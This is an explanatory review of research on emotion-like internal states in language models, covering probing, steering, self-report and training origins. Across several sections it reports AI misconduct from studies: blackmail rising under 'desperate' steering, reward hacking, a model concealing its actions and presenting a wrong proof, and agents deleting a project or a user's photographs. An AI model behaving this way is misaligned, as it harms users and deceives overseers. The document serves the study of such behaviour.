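# Sources of affect-like internal states in language-model agents, and how their effects are tested

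## What affect-like states are and the three ways they could arise

Affect-like states in language models are internal conditions that are organised like an emotion or mood and influence what a model does, whether or not it feels anything. They appear as patterns in the numbers a model computes while it processes text, such as a pattern that strengthens in passages about fear. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by strengthening these patterns themselves. In the best-known example, summarised in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found patterns for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", the model's rate of blackmail in a simulated company rose from 22% to 72%. Doing the reverse brought it to zero.

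The remedy for such a state depends on its origin. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) mentions cases in which Google's Gemini deleted a whole project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. If training produced that tendency, the developer has to change the training. If the state spread from another model's messages, the operator could filter or reword them. If repeated failure caused it, the fix is to change the task. Models also review code and grade answers, so it also matters whether such a state makes them worse judges.

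### Language models and agents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for each token that could come next, selects one, appends it and repeats. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer, which turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. The numbers at any point in the network are called activations. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the residual stream as the central object of the computation, because every component takes its input from it and adds its output to it. Saying that a model is in a fear-like state roughly means that its residual stream has shifted along a direction that researchers have linked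 to fear.

Tokens influence one another through attention. Each token yields a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains that the query encodes what information the token needs, the key encodes what information it can provide, and the value holds the content it contributes. The model compares the newest query with all the keys so far, converts the similarity scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in the KV cache.

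In ordinary use, the text so far fixes a given model's internal state, so the cache of stored computation can't hold a mood that the text doesn't determine. Qasim and colleagues deleted the cache in six models, recomputed everything from the tokens, and obtained exactly the same output when each model always chose its most probable next token. An experimenter can break the link between text and internal state by altering activations while the model processes a passage and then keeping the resulting cache. Berg and Kaiser (2026) did this in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, so they could compare runs in which every word was the same and only the stored computation differed.

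During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Later steps may include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used. Both pretraining and post-training can also shape how a model responds to setbacks.

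A model is an agent when it acts, receives the result and continues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over many steps with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. An agent fixing a bug might edit a file, run the tests, receive a report that three of them failed, and try again. The report reaches the model as tokens, just as an email or a novel would. The only difference is that the report's content depends on what the model just did.

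### Affect, valence and arousal

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on animals, which cannot report what they feel. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, explain that biologists write "anxiety-like" or "fear-like" when a state shares features with a human emotion and they want to leave open whether the animal experiences it. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, draws a comparison with memory. A person who remembers something has an experience, but nobody supposes that a laptop feels anything when it retrieves a photograph from its memory. In people, an affective state might begin when a traveller misses a train, and lead them to answer the next phone call curtly. An affect-like state in a model would follow the same pattern, in which an event causes a lingering condition that changes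 behaviour, but whether the model feels anything would remain an open question.

Valence is how good or bad a state is. Finding a coin in a photocopier produces a small positive state, and losing a wallet produces a larger negative one. Arousal is how activated or calm a state is. Hard interval training may leave a person pleased and energised, while gentle stretching may leave them pleased and relaxed. *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* combines the two into a map with four corners: excitement (pleasant, high arousal), calm (pleasant, low arousal), anxiety (unpleasant, high arousal) and lethargy (unpleasant, low arousal). Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, points out that this map cannot separate many emotions that are about equally unpleasant. Shame and guilt, for instance, differ in whether the person feels bad about themselves or about something they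 did.

Paul and Mendl also propose a definition that needs no self-report. A reward is anything an animal will work to get, a punisher is anything it will work to escape, and affective states are what rewards, punishers and their predictors produce. Single events produce short emotion-like states, while accumulated events produce longer mood-like ones. By that standard, the evidence on models is stronger for punishers than for rewards. The one model that Berg and Kaiser tested for this regularly removed a negative state they had imposed, but it did not work to bring on a positive one.

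Affect can also be either integral or incidental to a decision. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) imagine a person eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving seven-year-old girl, Rokia. The distress that the photograph causes is integral affect, because it comes from what the person is deciding about. The good mood from the sun and the ice cream is incidental affect, which has nothing to do with Rokia but may still change the size of the donation. Västfjäll and colleagues report that, in people, the influence of mood on judgement often disappears once someone draws attention to the mood's real cause, such as the weather.

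The same distinction applies to agents. An agent that reviews a program, finds a dangerous flaw and shifts towards alarm shows an integral response, which may be the right one. If an agent judges an unrelated program more harshly after failing at six puzzles, the response is incidental. Incidental states give a cleaner test of bias because they contain no information about the case being judged. Experimenters also cannot assume that integral and incidental affect add together. Västfjäll and colleagues describe shoppers who rated an excellent bed above the same bed with a fairly good chest, which suggests averaging. If affect combines in the same way, a mildly good mood could make a very favourable judgement less favourable.

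### Three candidate sources

The first possible source is training data. In this case, the model has the state, or a readiness to enter it, before it is deployed and encounters other agents or tasks. Researchers can test for this by comparing checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Soligo and colleagues did so and found that base models from three families expressed distress at similar rates, but that post-training increased distress in Google's Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. Because checkpoints differ in many ways at once, changing the training data and seeing the state change would be stronger evidence.

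A state might instead come from another agent. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, simulated a crowd in which each agent receives a verbal description of its neighbours' faces, gestures and voices. A language model then appraises the scene and returns new values for the agent's valence and arousal. No rule in the program copies emotion from one agent to the next, yet alarm spread outward from a few frightened agents as a moving front. The valence and arousal are numbers that the model writes on request, so the experiment shows only that declared states spread. Showing that an affect-like state spreads would require measuring the receiving model's internal state before and after it processes the other agent's output. It would also require a control message that conveys the same facts in a neutral tone, because the facts alone, such as news of a fire, can cause alarm.

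The remaining possible source is the agent's own history, meaning what it did and what followed. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers over several turns and found more frustration in its replies than in matched conversations without the rejections. This is consistent with outcomes affecting the model's state, but a rejection is also a message from someone else, so the model could also be picking up emotion from the user. Soligo and colleagues worded most of their rejections flatly ("No, that's not right. Try again."), which leaves little emotion to pick up. In their eight-turn test, Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 out of 10, but part of that rise could come from the model continuing its own distressed prose, since its earlier apologies stay in the conversation.

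Evidence for this source therefore requires comparing an agent that fails with one that processes a record of someone else failing in the same way. The KV cache limits what this comparison can reveal. When the model runs normally, identical text produces an identical state, so any effect of its own outcomes must depend on the parts of the text that mark an action as the model's own.

The sources can also combine, and probably do. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) rewarded and punished models in a maze of emotionally neutral symbols. The training engaged an internal axis of functional welfare, which represents how well things are going relative to the system's goals and existed before any maze training. In such a case, the outcome activates a pattern that earlier training supplied. Jhaveri and colleagues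 make the same point about failure in general, since pretraining text describes people who are crushed by failure, people who are energised by it and people who barely notice it. An alarmed message from another agent could also activate a pattern supplied by earlier training.

The pattern and its influence on behaviour can have different origins. Jhaveri and colleagues note that the valence directions in OLMo barely changed between the base model and its later versions. Yet Berg and Kaiser found that the model's choices hardly depended on hidden valence in the base model and came to depend on it mainly during DPO. The question "Where did this state come from?" can therefore mean where the pattern originated, how it came to influence behaviour, or what triggered it on a particular occasion. An experiment that answers one of these questions can leave the others open.

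### The objection from emotion research

In June 2026 the psychologists Amit Goldenberg of Harvard and James Gross of Stanford challenged Anthropic's use of the phrase "functional emotions". They ask whether the states do two things that emotions do, which are to interpret situations and to reorganise processing in response. Their objection doesn't depend on consciousness, and they say that a lack of feelings, facial expressions or bodily arousal would not disqualify a language model.

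Interpretation happens through appraisal, the evaluation of an event as new, relevant, controllable or someone's fault. Goldenberg and Gross grant that Claude's representations track the emotional significance of a conversation somewhat as appraisal does, but they object to inferring a state of fear from a consistent internal pattern for fear. Human emotion is variable. The same event frightens one person and excites another, and a meta-analysis of brain imaging by Lindquist and colleagues found no consistent, specific regional activity for individual emotions. A stable fear pattern therefore looks to Goldenberg and Gross like a learned concept of fear. Their caution about what such a pattern means is fair, but the contrast with brains is less sharp than it seems, because researchers commonly extract these patterns by averaging over many passages, which hides variation between instances.

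The second function is harder for models. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and biases memory towards emotional material. Anger increases the motivation to approach and confront. These changes last longer than a reflex and fade as the situation resolves. Goldenberg and Gross call the evidence on this function "mixed", but their description of Claude suggests that it lacks the function. They see changed outputs but no narrowed attention, faster decisions or shift in motivation. They base this partly on the model's architecture, in which each pass through the network has a fixed computational structure.

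That architectural argument is weak. The structure is fixed, but the model computes its attention weights afresh from the residual stream, so a state that shifts the stream can in principle shift what the model attends to. So far there is little evidence on whether this happens. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gave emotional words in a user's message 1.89 times as much attention per token as other words. This shows that emotional content draws attention, but not that attention narrows, which would require a fear-like state, once in place, to change how the model handles everything else.

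On persistence, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that a model can maintain an emotional trajectory across a conversation by retrieving earlier emotion representations from its cache. Decision speed may also have a counterpart in the number of tokens a model writes before it commits to an answer, even if it uses the same computation for every token. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov report the closest thing to a coordinated change. When they steered models towards the punished end of their axis, negative self-reports, excessive backtracking, refusals and uncertainty all increased. This required steering, however, and Jhaveri and colleagues conclude from their survey of such studies that naturally occurring states are weaker than steered ones.

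Zare reaches nearly the same conclusion as Goldenberg and Gross through philosophical argument. Zare writes that interventions show emotion representations have causal effects, but do not yet show the joint modulation of appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act that is characteristic of affect. Goldenberg and Gross say that sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the type and likelihood of responses would change their minds, in any substrate. Their example is groups of people under threat, whose collective attention narrows and whose decisions speed up even though the fear is not located in any single body.

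### What the word commits one to

Calling a state "affect-like" is a weaker claim than calling it a "functional emotion" in Goldenberg and Gross's sense. Zare distinguishes what a state feels like from what it does and how it relates to other states, and the term covers only the last two. It means that the state exists inside the model as well as in its wording, that it is organised like emotion (at least by valence and arousal), and that changing it changes behaviour. It does not imply feeling or a lasting character, and it leaves open whether the state reorganises attention or speed as fear does in people.

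Distressed language alone does not meet even this modest standard. Jhaveri and colleagues gave Gemma impossible puzzles and rejected its answers. After seven rejections, another model rated Gemma's replies as highly frustrated, but the researchers' measure of frustration in Gemma's activations did not change significantly.

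## Finding and measuring a state inside the model

Jhaveri and colleagues could distinguish Gemma's frustrated wording from its internal state only because they had a measure of frustration that did not rely on the wording. Such measures usually use an emotion direction, a direction in a model's activations along which one emotion concept, or valence in general, varies. Researchers project a new activation onto this direction to get a single number, a measurement they call a probe. In steering, they add the same direction to the activations while the model runs, to induce or suppress the state. Errors in the direction also affect every later experiment that uses it to test where a state came from.

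### From passages to a direction

Much recent work follows the method of Anthropic's April 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories depicting each of 171 emotions (Peiris, *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, 2026), then recorded the model's activations on those stories. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied the method to an open Gemma model. For each story and layer, it averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onward, by which point a story has established its emotion, and then averaged the results across all the stories for each emotion.

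Some studies use passages other than stories. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) used 7,417 Reddit comments that people had labelled with one of eight emotions. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had the model write the passages by answering the same 20 to 24 neutral questions under two system prompts, one for each end of a scale such as happy to sad. Neither procedure captures a state that arose by itself, because averages over stories reflect how a model represents an emotion it reads about, and averages over its own answers reflect how it writes when told to express one.

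The average for "afraid" also contains everything else that the passages have in common, such as English grammar and storytelling habits. To remove these shared features, researchers subtract the average for a contrasting set of passages. Anthropic subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions, Khan and colleagues subtracted the mean of the other seven, and Martorell and Bianchi subtracted the opposite end of the scale. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, paired good news about a PhD application with a neutral sentence about an email from the same programme. The choice of contrast determines what the resulting direction represents. Subtracting the mean of many emotions gives a direction for how fear differs from other emotions, but it also removes what distinguishes emotional text from neutral text.

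Some unwanted variation survives the subtraction. Researchers therefore run the model on emotionally neutral text and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They take the leading components until these explain half of the variance and remove them from the emotion direction. The whole calculation is

v = (I − UUᵀ)(h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ is the average activation on passages that depict the state, and h₋ is the contrast mean. The columns of U are the neutral components, each of length one and at right angles to the others. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying h₊ − h₋ by UUᵀ gives the part that lies along the neutral components, so multiplying by I − UUᵀ removes that part.

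This example uses two dimensions, though real activations have thousands. Let h₊ = (4, 3) and h₋ = (1, 1), and suppose that neutral text varies only along the second axis, so the neutral component is (0, 1). The difference h₊ − h₋ is (3, 2). Its part along the neutral component is (0, 2), and subtracting that leaves v = (3, 0).

The arithmetic deletes the second coordinate whatever it meant, so if fear really did raise it by 2, that information is lost. Khan and colleagues found that the step greatly improved emotion recognition, measured by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the emotion scores above a random text without it (0.5 is guessing). The average across layers rose from 0.616 to 0.883 in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and from 0.611 to 0.891 in one with 3 billion. But the cleaned directions were no better at predicting whether a text was positive or negative.

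The 50% rule also removes a different number of directions in different models. At the layers Khan and colleagues chose, one component explained more than 99% of the variance on neutral text, so the rule removed only one direction. Martorell and Bianchi found a related problem in Gemma 3, where one coordinate accounts for a large share of the variance. Unless they divided each coordinate by its variance, the separation between the two ends of a scale collapsed or changed sign over whole ranges of layers. Anthropic has not published its neutral transcripts either, so the replication in Gemma had to use reconstructed ones.

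### Layer, dose and validation

A model with 46 layers yields 46 versions of each direction, so the researcher has to choose which to use. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell pairs of emotions apart at every layer. The emotions generally became easier to separate toward the middle of the network and slightly harder at the end. To steer the much larger Llama 3 70B, they picked the three layers where accuracy rose most from the previous layer. Khan and colleagues tested each layer on two datasets of emotional text and scored it by the worse result, which favours layers that work on both. They did not use sentiment labels to choose a layer, so the choice could not favour the sentiment effects they later tested.

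Different emotions may need to be measured at different layers. Venkatesh located valence by activation patching, which runs the model on one prompt while replacing its activations at one layer with those from another prompt. In three small models, bad news had its largest effect at 14–27% of the network's depth and good news at 53–66%. If that holds more widely, measuring at a layer chosen using positive examples could miss much of the negative signal.

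For steering, the researcher also has to choose a dose. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) defines the dose as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the model's activations at that layer. In the two-dimensional example, the activation (4, 3) has length 5 and v has length 3, so adding v once is a dose of 0.6 and produces (7, 3). Khan and colleagues used doses of at most 0.05, while Ferrara used 0.3 to 1.5. High doses can degrade the output. At 1.5, between 65% and 100% of the answers Ferrara collected under continuous steering did not fit the requested format.

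The last step is to test the direction on text that wasn't used to build it. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) built directions for 23 emotions, using 250 neutral stories for the cleaning step, and tested them on 40 new stories per emotion. When the 23 emotions were ranked for each new story, the correct one came 3.9th on average, compared with 12th by chance. The paper notes that this shows the directions distinguish the emotion concepts used to build them, but not that they measure an emotion. Testing on new text is more important when the corpus is small, as in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), which averaged only nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral ones.

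### Decoding, removing and adding

A direction that passes validation can support three claims of different strength. Suppose a passage produces the activation (4, 3), where the first coordinate measures the state. Reading off the 4 decodes the state. If setting that coordinate to zero, which gives (0, 3), makes the model worse at something, the model was using the information. If adding 3 to the first coordinate, which gives (7, 3), changes the model's behaviour, the model responds to the direction when it is artificially increased.

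Decoding is the weakest of these because the researcher trains the classifier separately, so it can use information that the model never uses. Choi and Weber's classifiers told pairs of emotions apart with more than 90% accuracy on average at every layer of Gemma 2 9B, although the model itself named the right emotion for only about 19% of the comments. The comparison favors the classifiers, because they chose between two emotions while the model chose from a long list, and they were given only comments that the model had labeled correctly. Choi and Weber say that high accuracy shows only that the information is present.

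Khan and colleagues ran all three tests on the same two models. In the decoding test, they reduced each tweet to eight scores, one per emotion direction, and trained a simple classifier to predict from these scores whether the tweet was positive or negative. In the removal test, they deleted the whole space spanned by the eight directions and asked the model to label the tweets.

| Test on tweets (Khan and colleagues) | 0.5-billion model | 3-billion model |
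|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy, emotion directions | 88.66% | 90.70% |
| Classifier accuracy, random directions | 53.11% | 54.22% |
| Accuracy lost by removing the emotion space | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
| Accuracy lost by removing a random space | 0.78 points | 0.46 points |
| Extra loss after matching the size of the change | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

The last row shows why a control should match the size of the change as well as the number of dimensions. Removing the emotion space looked about ten to twenty times as harmful as removing a random space with the same number of dimensions. But activations are not spread evenly, and removing the emotion space changed 8.10% of their squared length in the larger model, against 0.35% for a random space. When Khan and colleagues removed only enough of the emotion space to make a change of equal size, most of the difference disappeared.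 On sentences from film reviews, the remaining extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, neither significant after correction for multiple tests.

Their steering results were stronger. They steered the model along a valence direction, the average of the four pleasant emotions minus the average of the four unpleasant ones, and measured the change in the gap between its log-probabilities for "positive" and "negative". On tweets, at a dose of 0.05, the cleaned direction moved the gap by 1.21 in the larger model, while the most effective of 50 random directions moved it by 0.59. Without the cleaning step, the valence direction moved it by only 0.28, less than some of the random directions did. So these models respond readily when steered along the direction but depend on it only modestly, and perhaps not at all on one of the two datasets.

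A random direction is a fair control for steering only if it disturbs the model as much as the emotion direction does. In the main experiments, Ferrara rescaled the random directions until they shifted the next-token probabilities by the same amount, to within 3%. Without this step, a model that reacted to any disruption would seem to react to the emotion.

Anthropic's study uses decoding and steering. Steering is an intervention, so the rise in blackmail when the model is steered toward "desperate" or away from "calm" is a causal result. Venkatesh understates this evidence by calling it primarily correlational. The criticism is partly fair, though, because steering doesn't show which layers a model relies on when nobody intervenes.

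### Emotion in the text or a state of the model

A direction built from emotional text will respond to tone, and nearly everything a model reads has a tone. Khan and colleagues computed a sentiment direction, the difference between average activations on positive and negative tweets, and measured how much of it lies in the space spanned by their eight emotion directions. The share was 59% in the smaller model and 57% in the larger one, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces. A high score for joy may therefore mean only that the tweet is positive. Steering with the sentiment direction also had a larger effect than steering with the valence direction in every setting. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

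Distinguishing a model's internal state from the words it is reading matters most for agents. The log of a failed test is full of words such as "error" and "failed", and a distress probe whose reading rises while the model reads the log could be responding to those words. Taking the reading later, on neutral text after the log, would reduce the problem. Comparing that reading with one taken the same way after an equally negative log about someone else's program would reduce it further.

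Venkatesh tried to rule out a different confound, the topic. Each of 100 sets contained a piece of good news, a piece of bad news and a neutral sentence about the same event. Venkatesh scored how far the model's next word leaned towards a group including "congratulations" and "wonderful" rather than one including "okay", "noted" and "sorry". Good news scored above the neutral sentence and bad news below it in 69%, 80% or 85% of the sets, depending on the model. A model that recognised only the topic would respond the same way to both. Good and bad news also differ in sentiment, as "accepted" and "rejected" do, so the test rules out topic but not sentiment. It also measures the model's reply, and a model could reply fittingly to bad news just by understanding it, without any further internal state.

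Even a probe that measures emotion correctly may not show whose emotion it is. Peiris reports that, in Anthropic's study, the same representation became active whether Claude was processing a fictional character's situation, the user's or its own. Ferrara tested this with the pain direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found in open models. Sentences describing pain in the first person moved activations about twice as far along this direction as the same sentences in the third person, so it carries some information about who is in pain. But first-person and third-person pain share much of their representation. A direction built from the third-person sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.63 to 0.73 with the first-person direction, where 1 would mean the two were the same.

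Ferrara also quoted 20 insults and threats aimed at the assistant, a coworker or the user. In the largest model, the version aimed at the assistant produced the highest reading in 15 of 64 layers, most of them early. In most layers from the middle of the network onward, the versions aimed at other people produced higher readings. A researcher who looked at only one layer could therefore find a stronger response to harm to the assistant or to harm to others, depending on the layer.

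Peiris raises the broader doubt that a "desperation" direction might track the situation (few options left, a deadline, no way out) with no emotion involved, because people describe desperate situations in desperate language. On this view, steering with the direction works because the direction is a proxy for the situation, and it will fail where the two no longer match. Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Its desperation reading rose during honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Readings for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

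Positive emotion over a wrong proof, which Peiris finds anomalous, resembles the relief of a student who wrongly believes that the homework is finished. Another of Peiris's observations is harder to dismiss. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation increased reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing the task, yet the text stayed composed. Steering it away from calm also increased reward hacking, but the text became agitated, with capital letters and interruptions. These results fit a representation of the situation, though they also fit an affect-like state that can alter choices without altering tone.

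The two accounts may be hard to separate in principle because, as Goldenberg and Gross stress, appraising a situation is part of what emotions do. Peiris does offer a test, based on two episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many small features without a preset list of concepts, and found that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. It did not report emotion readings for the same episodes. If those readings turned out flat, monitoring based on emotion directions would miss this kind of misconduct.

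### Asking the model

Asking a model about its state would be much simpler than probing it. Self-report needs no access to activations, so it works on commercial models, and psychologists have relied on rating scales for decades. The first version of Martorell and Bianchi's paper reported encouraging results from 40 everyday conversations with Llama 3.2 3B. At each turn, they asked the model to rate a state, such as how happy it was, from 0 to 9. Because its most probable answer was nearly always one of a few digits, they used the average of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. The correlation between this average and probe readings taken before the question was 0.40 to 0.76, depending on the concept.

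Their revised version, retitled *Don't Ask*, reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It covers eight models, with 100 conversations for each. Its main analysis adjusts for the turn, so a rating and a probe reading no longer agree merely because both drift as a conversation goes on. At each turn, Martorell and Bianchi copied the conversation, asked for the rating only in the copy, and read the probe at several points. One reading was averaged over the model's response before the question, and another was taken at the token where the model began its answer. For comparison, they took a reading at the start of the model's next message in the original conversation, which followed an ordinary user message instead of the question.

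Asking for a rating changed the state that the probe measured. The ratings mostly tracked the state after this change, and Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the models drew on the earlier state. Even the agreement between the ratings and the later state is hard to interpret, because the later probe reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating digit and may partly reflect the digit itself.

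The ratings were also often more closely associated with the probe for a different concept than with the probe for their own. A model's rating of itself was associated almost as strongly with its rating of the user (standardised associations of 0.27 to 0.38) as with its rating of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44). Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, distinguished themselves from the user better, but their ratings did not track the state before the question any better. Steering moved the ratings in the expected direction, so they depend to some extent on internal states, but they are a poor measure of a model's state before the question.

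Researchers can test self-report more strictly by creating the state themselves, because then they know the right answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a "thought" might be injected into their activations, then steered them with the direction for a word such as "dust" and asked whether they noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. This rules out successes in which the model inferred the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers and now several generations old, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and steering strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

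To check whether injecting a direction merely makes a model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected the same directions during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The rate of yes answers did not rise. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. None of the base models tested did better than chance, which suggests that post-training matters for this ability. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not show that the model represents the state as its own, and that an artificial injection may differ from anything that happens in normal use.

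Whether a model reports an injection depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used a prompt stating that half of the trials would contain an injection, which makes both answers plausible. *Latent Introspection* (2026) steered the model only during an earlier turn and asked about the injection after removing the steering, so the injection's effects remained only in the KV cache. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. With other prompts, accuracy reached 84%. A model that answers "no" may therefore still have access to the correct answer.

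Ferrara applied the approach to an affect-like state, in the most thorough test so far. Models received neutral tasks while the experimenter added the pain direction, and then had to say whether anything had changed, choosing among pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional character, and nothing. In the main experiments, Ferrara switched the steering off before the report. There were four comparisons:

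- sham trials with no steering;
- sadness and fear directions of the same length;
- random directions that disrupted the output equally;
- a text-only condition, in which the model saw the answer it had written under steering but none of the altered activations.

The text-only condition matters because steering changes what a model writes, and the model could work out its state from its own words. Tests of pain, sadness and fear on the smaller models covered 108 combinations of emotion, dose, wording and model. In 106 of them, there was no trial in which the model named the emotion correctly with the altered activations but not from the text alone.

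A model might report a state more accurately if asked while the state is still present, so Ferrara kept the steering on through the question and the answer. At a dose of about 0.6, Qwen2.5 32B reported no change in 100% of its answers, Llama 3.1 8B in 93.6%, and Qwen2.5 7B in 78.1%. None of the three models named pain in any answer.

At a steering dose of 1.5, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but it also named pain in 38.3% of cases when it judged the tone of a neutral passage by someone else under the same steering. The steering affected its output generally, not just its self-reports. The results were somewhat better for sadness and fear, which the models named more often about themselves than about the neutral passage in six of 20 comparisons.

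The information was still present when the models began to answer. A probe at the position where the report begins distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, against 58% to 77% in the text-only condition. Steering along the pain direction also changed behaviour. When Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials when steered along the pain direction and in none without steering.

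One weakness of the test is that "pain" may be the wrong answer. When steered along the pain direction, Llama completed "I feel" with words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and never with words for physical pain, so the direction may encode something closer to self-reproach. A wrong label cannot explain why the models so often chose "nothing", but a trained habit of denying feelings might. Ferrara tested this with versions of Qwen that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained out of the habit. These versions mostly switched to the option describing a push without emotional character. Under one wording, the smaller version chose that option in more than 90% of trials, with or without steering.

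A different prompt might still change the result. Ferrara tried eight ways of asking in the smaller models but only three in Qwen2.5 32B, where, as Ferrara notes, *Latent Introspection* had found hidden signs of detection. Larger models might also respond differently, since Lindsey's best results came from much more capable systems.

Ferrara also trained models to report the state, using transcripts with identical text so that only the activations revealed the answer. The models then named the state correctly in every new task, but the skill carried over poorly to other states. Ferrara trained Qwen2.5 7B on six directions and tested it on five others. With the wording used in training, it named the new ones in at most 6% of trials and reported sadness as pain every time. It did better with a new first-person wording, naming anger in 51% of trials but sadness in only 17.5%. Training seems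 to have taught it labels for particular directions more than a general way of reporting its states. This leaves open whether untrained models lack a way to put such a state into words or have one that they do not use.

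## Testing whether a state comes from training data

A language model could acquire an emotion direction simply because tracking emotion helps it predict text. Suppose a story says that Maria's grant has gone to someone else and her phone is ringing. A model that tracks her disappointment will give more probability to "she let it ring" than a model that doesn't, and pretraining rewards every improvement in prediction. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a much simpler network only to predict the next byte of text. The network developed a single unit that tracked sentiment and influenced its output.

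Having the concept of an emotion is different from being disposed to enter the state. A sailor who never gets seasick can still describe seasickness accurately. Zare concedes that a model trained to compress human text may inherit the relations among fear, anger, joy and shame without any affect of its own. Steering does not distinguish between the two, because strengthening a concept that the model uses to predict text will change the text it produces. According to Zare, evidence of the model's own affect would have to track what happens to the model itself.

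Training could give a model concepts of emotions, a disposition to react in emotion-like ways, or both. Researchers test for the concepts by checking whether models with different training organise emotions in the same way. They test for the disposition by provoking models from different stages of training in the same way and comparing their reactions.

### The concept in open models

Anthropic's method gives one direction for each of 171 emotions. To check whether these directions are organised like human emotions, researchers find the axis along which they differ most and correlate each emotion's position on it with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotion is (its valence). They repeat this with the second axis and ratings of arousal. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlations were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

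Claude is a post-trained model, so those figures can't show which stage of training produced the pattern. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* therefore repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories by Claude and changing only the model that processed them. The valence correlation was 0.72, and the first axis carried 26.7% of the variance, against about 27% in Claude. Pretraining alone is evidently enough to produce a valence axis. Arousal correlated at 0.67, nearly the same as in Claude, but only with the full set of 171 emotions and only in late layers. The study required each axis to appear consistently across smaller sets of emotions and different depths, so it does not count arousal as replicated.

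*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* explains part of why arousal correlations are weak. It had two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of stories, then measured both models on both sets. Valence correlations peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. Picking the best of about 30 or 40 layers inflates these values somewhat, but even the weakest pairing of model and stories peaked at 0.72. The arousal correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories, but with Gemma's it peaked at 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. Because both models improved on Gemma's stories, the difference probably lies in the stories, which may simply contain more descriptions of high and low arousal.

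The two models also represented valence at different depths. In Apertus, the representation was nearly absent from the first half of the network and then rose sharply, whereas in Gemma it peaked before the middle and then faded. A researcher who measured Gemma-4-E4B only at the usual two-thirds depth could wrongly conclude that it barely represents valence. Both models are post-trained, so this study extends the finding to new model families but does not show when in training the pattern appeared.

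*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) directly compares base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. It runs the same stories through all six models and reports correlations with human ratings.

| Gemma 2 size (parameters) | Valence, base | Valence, post-trained | Arousal, base | Arousal, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
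| 2 billion | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 9 billion | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 27 billion | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
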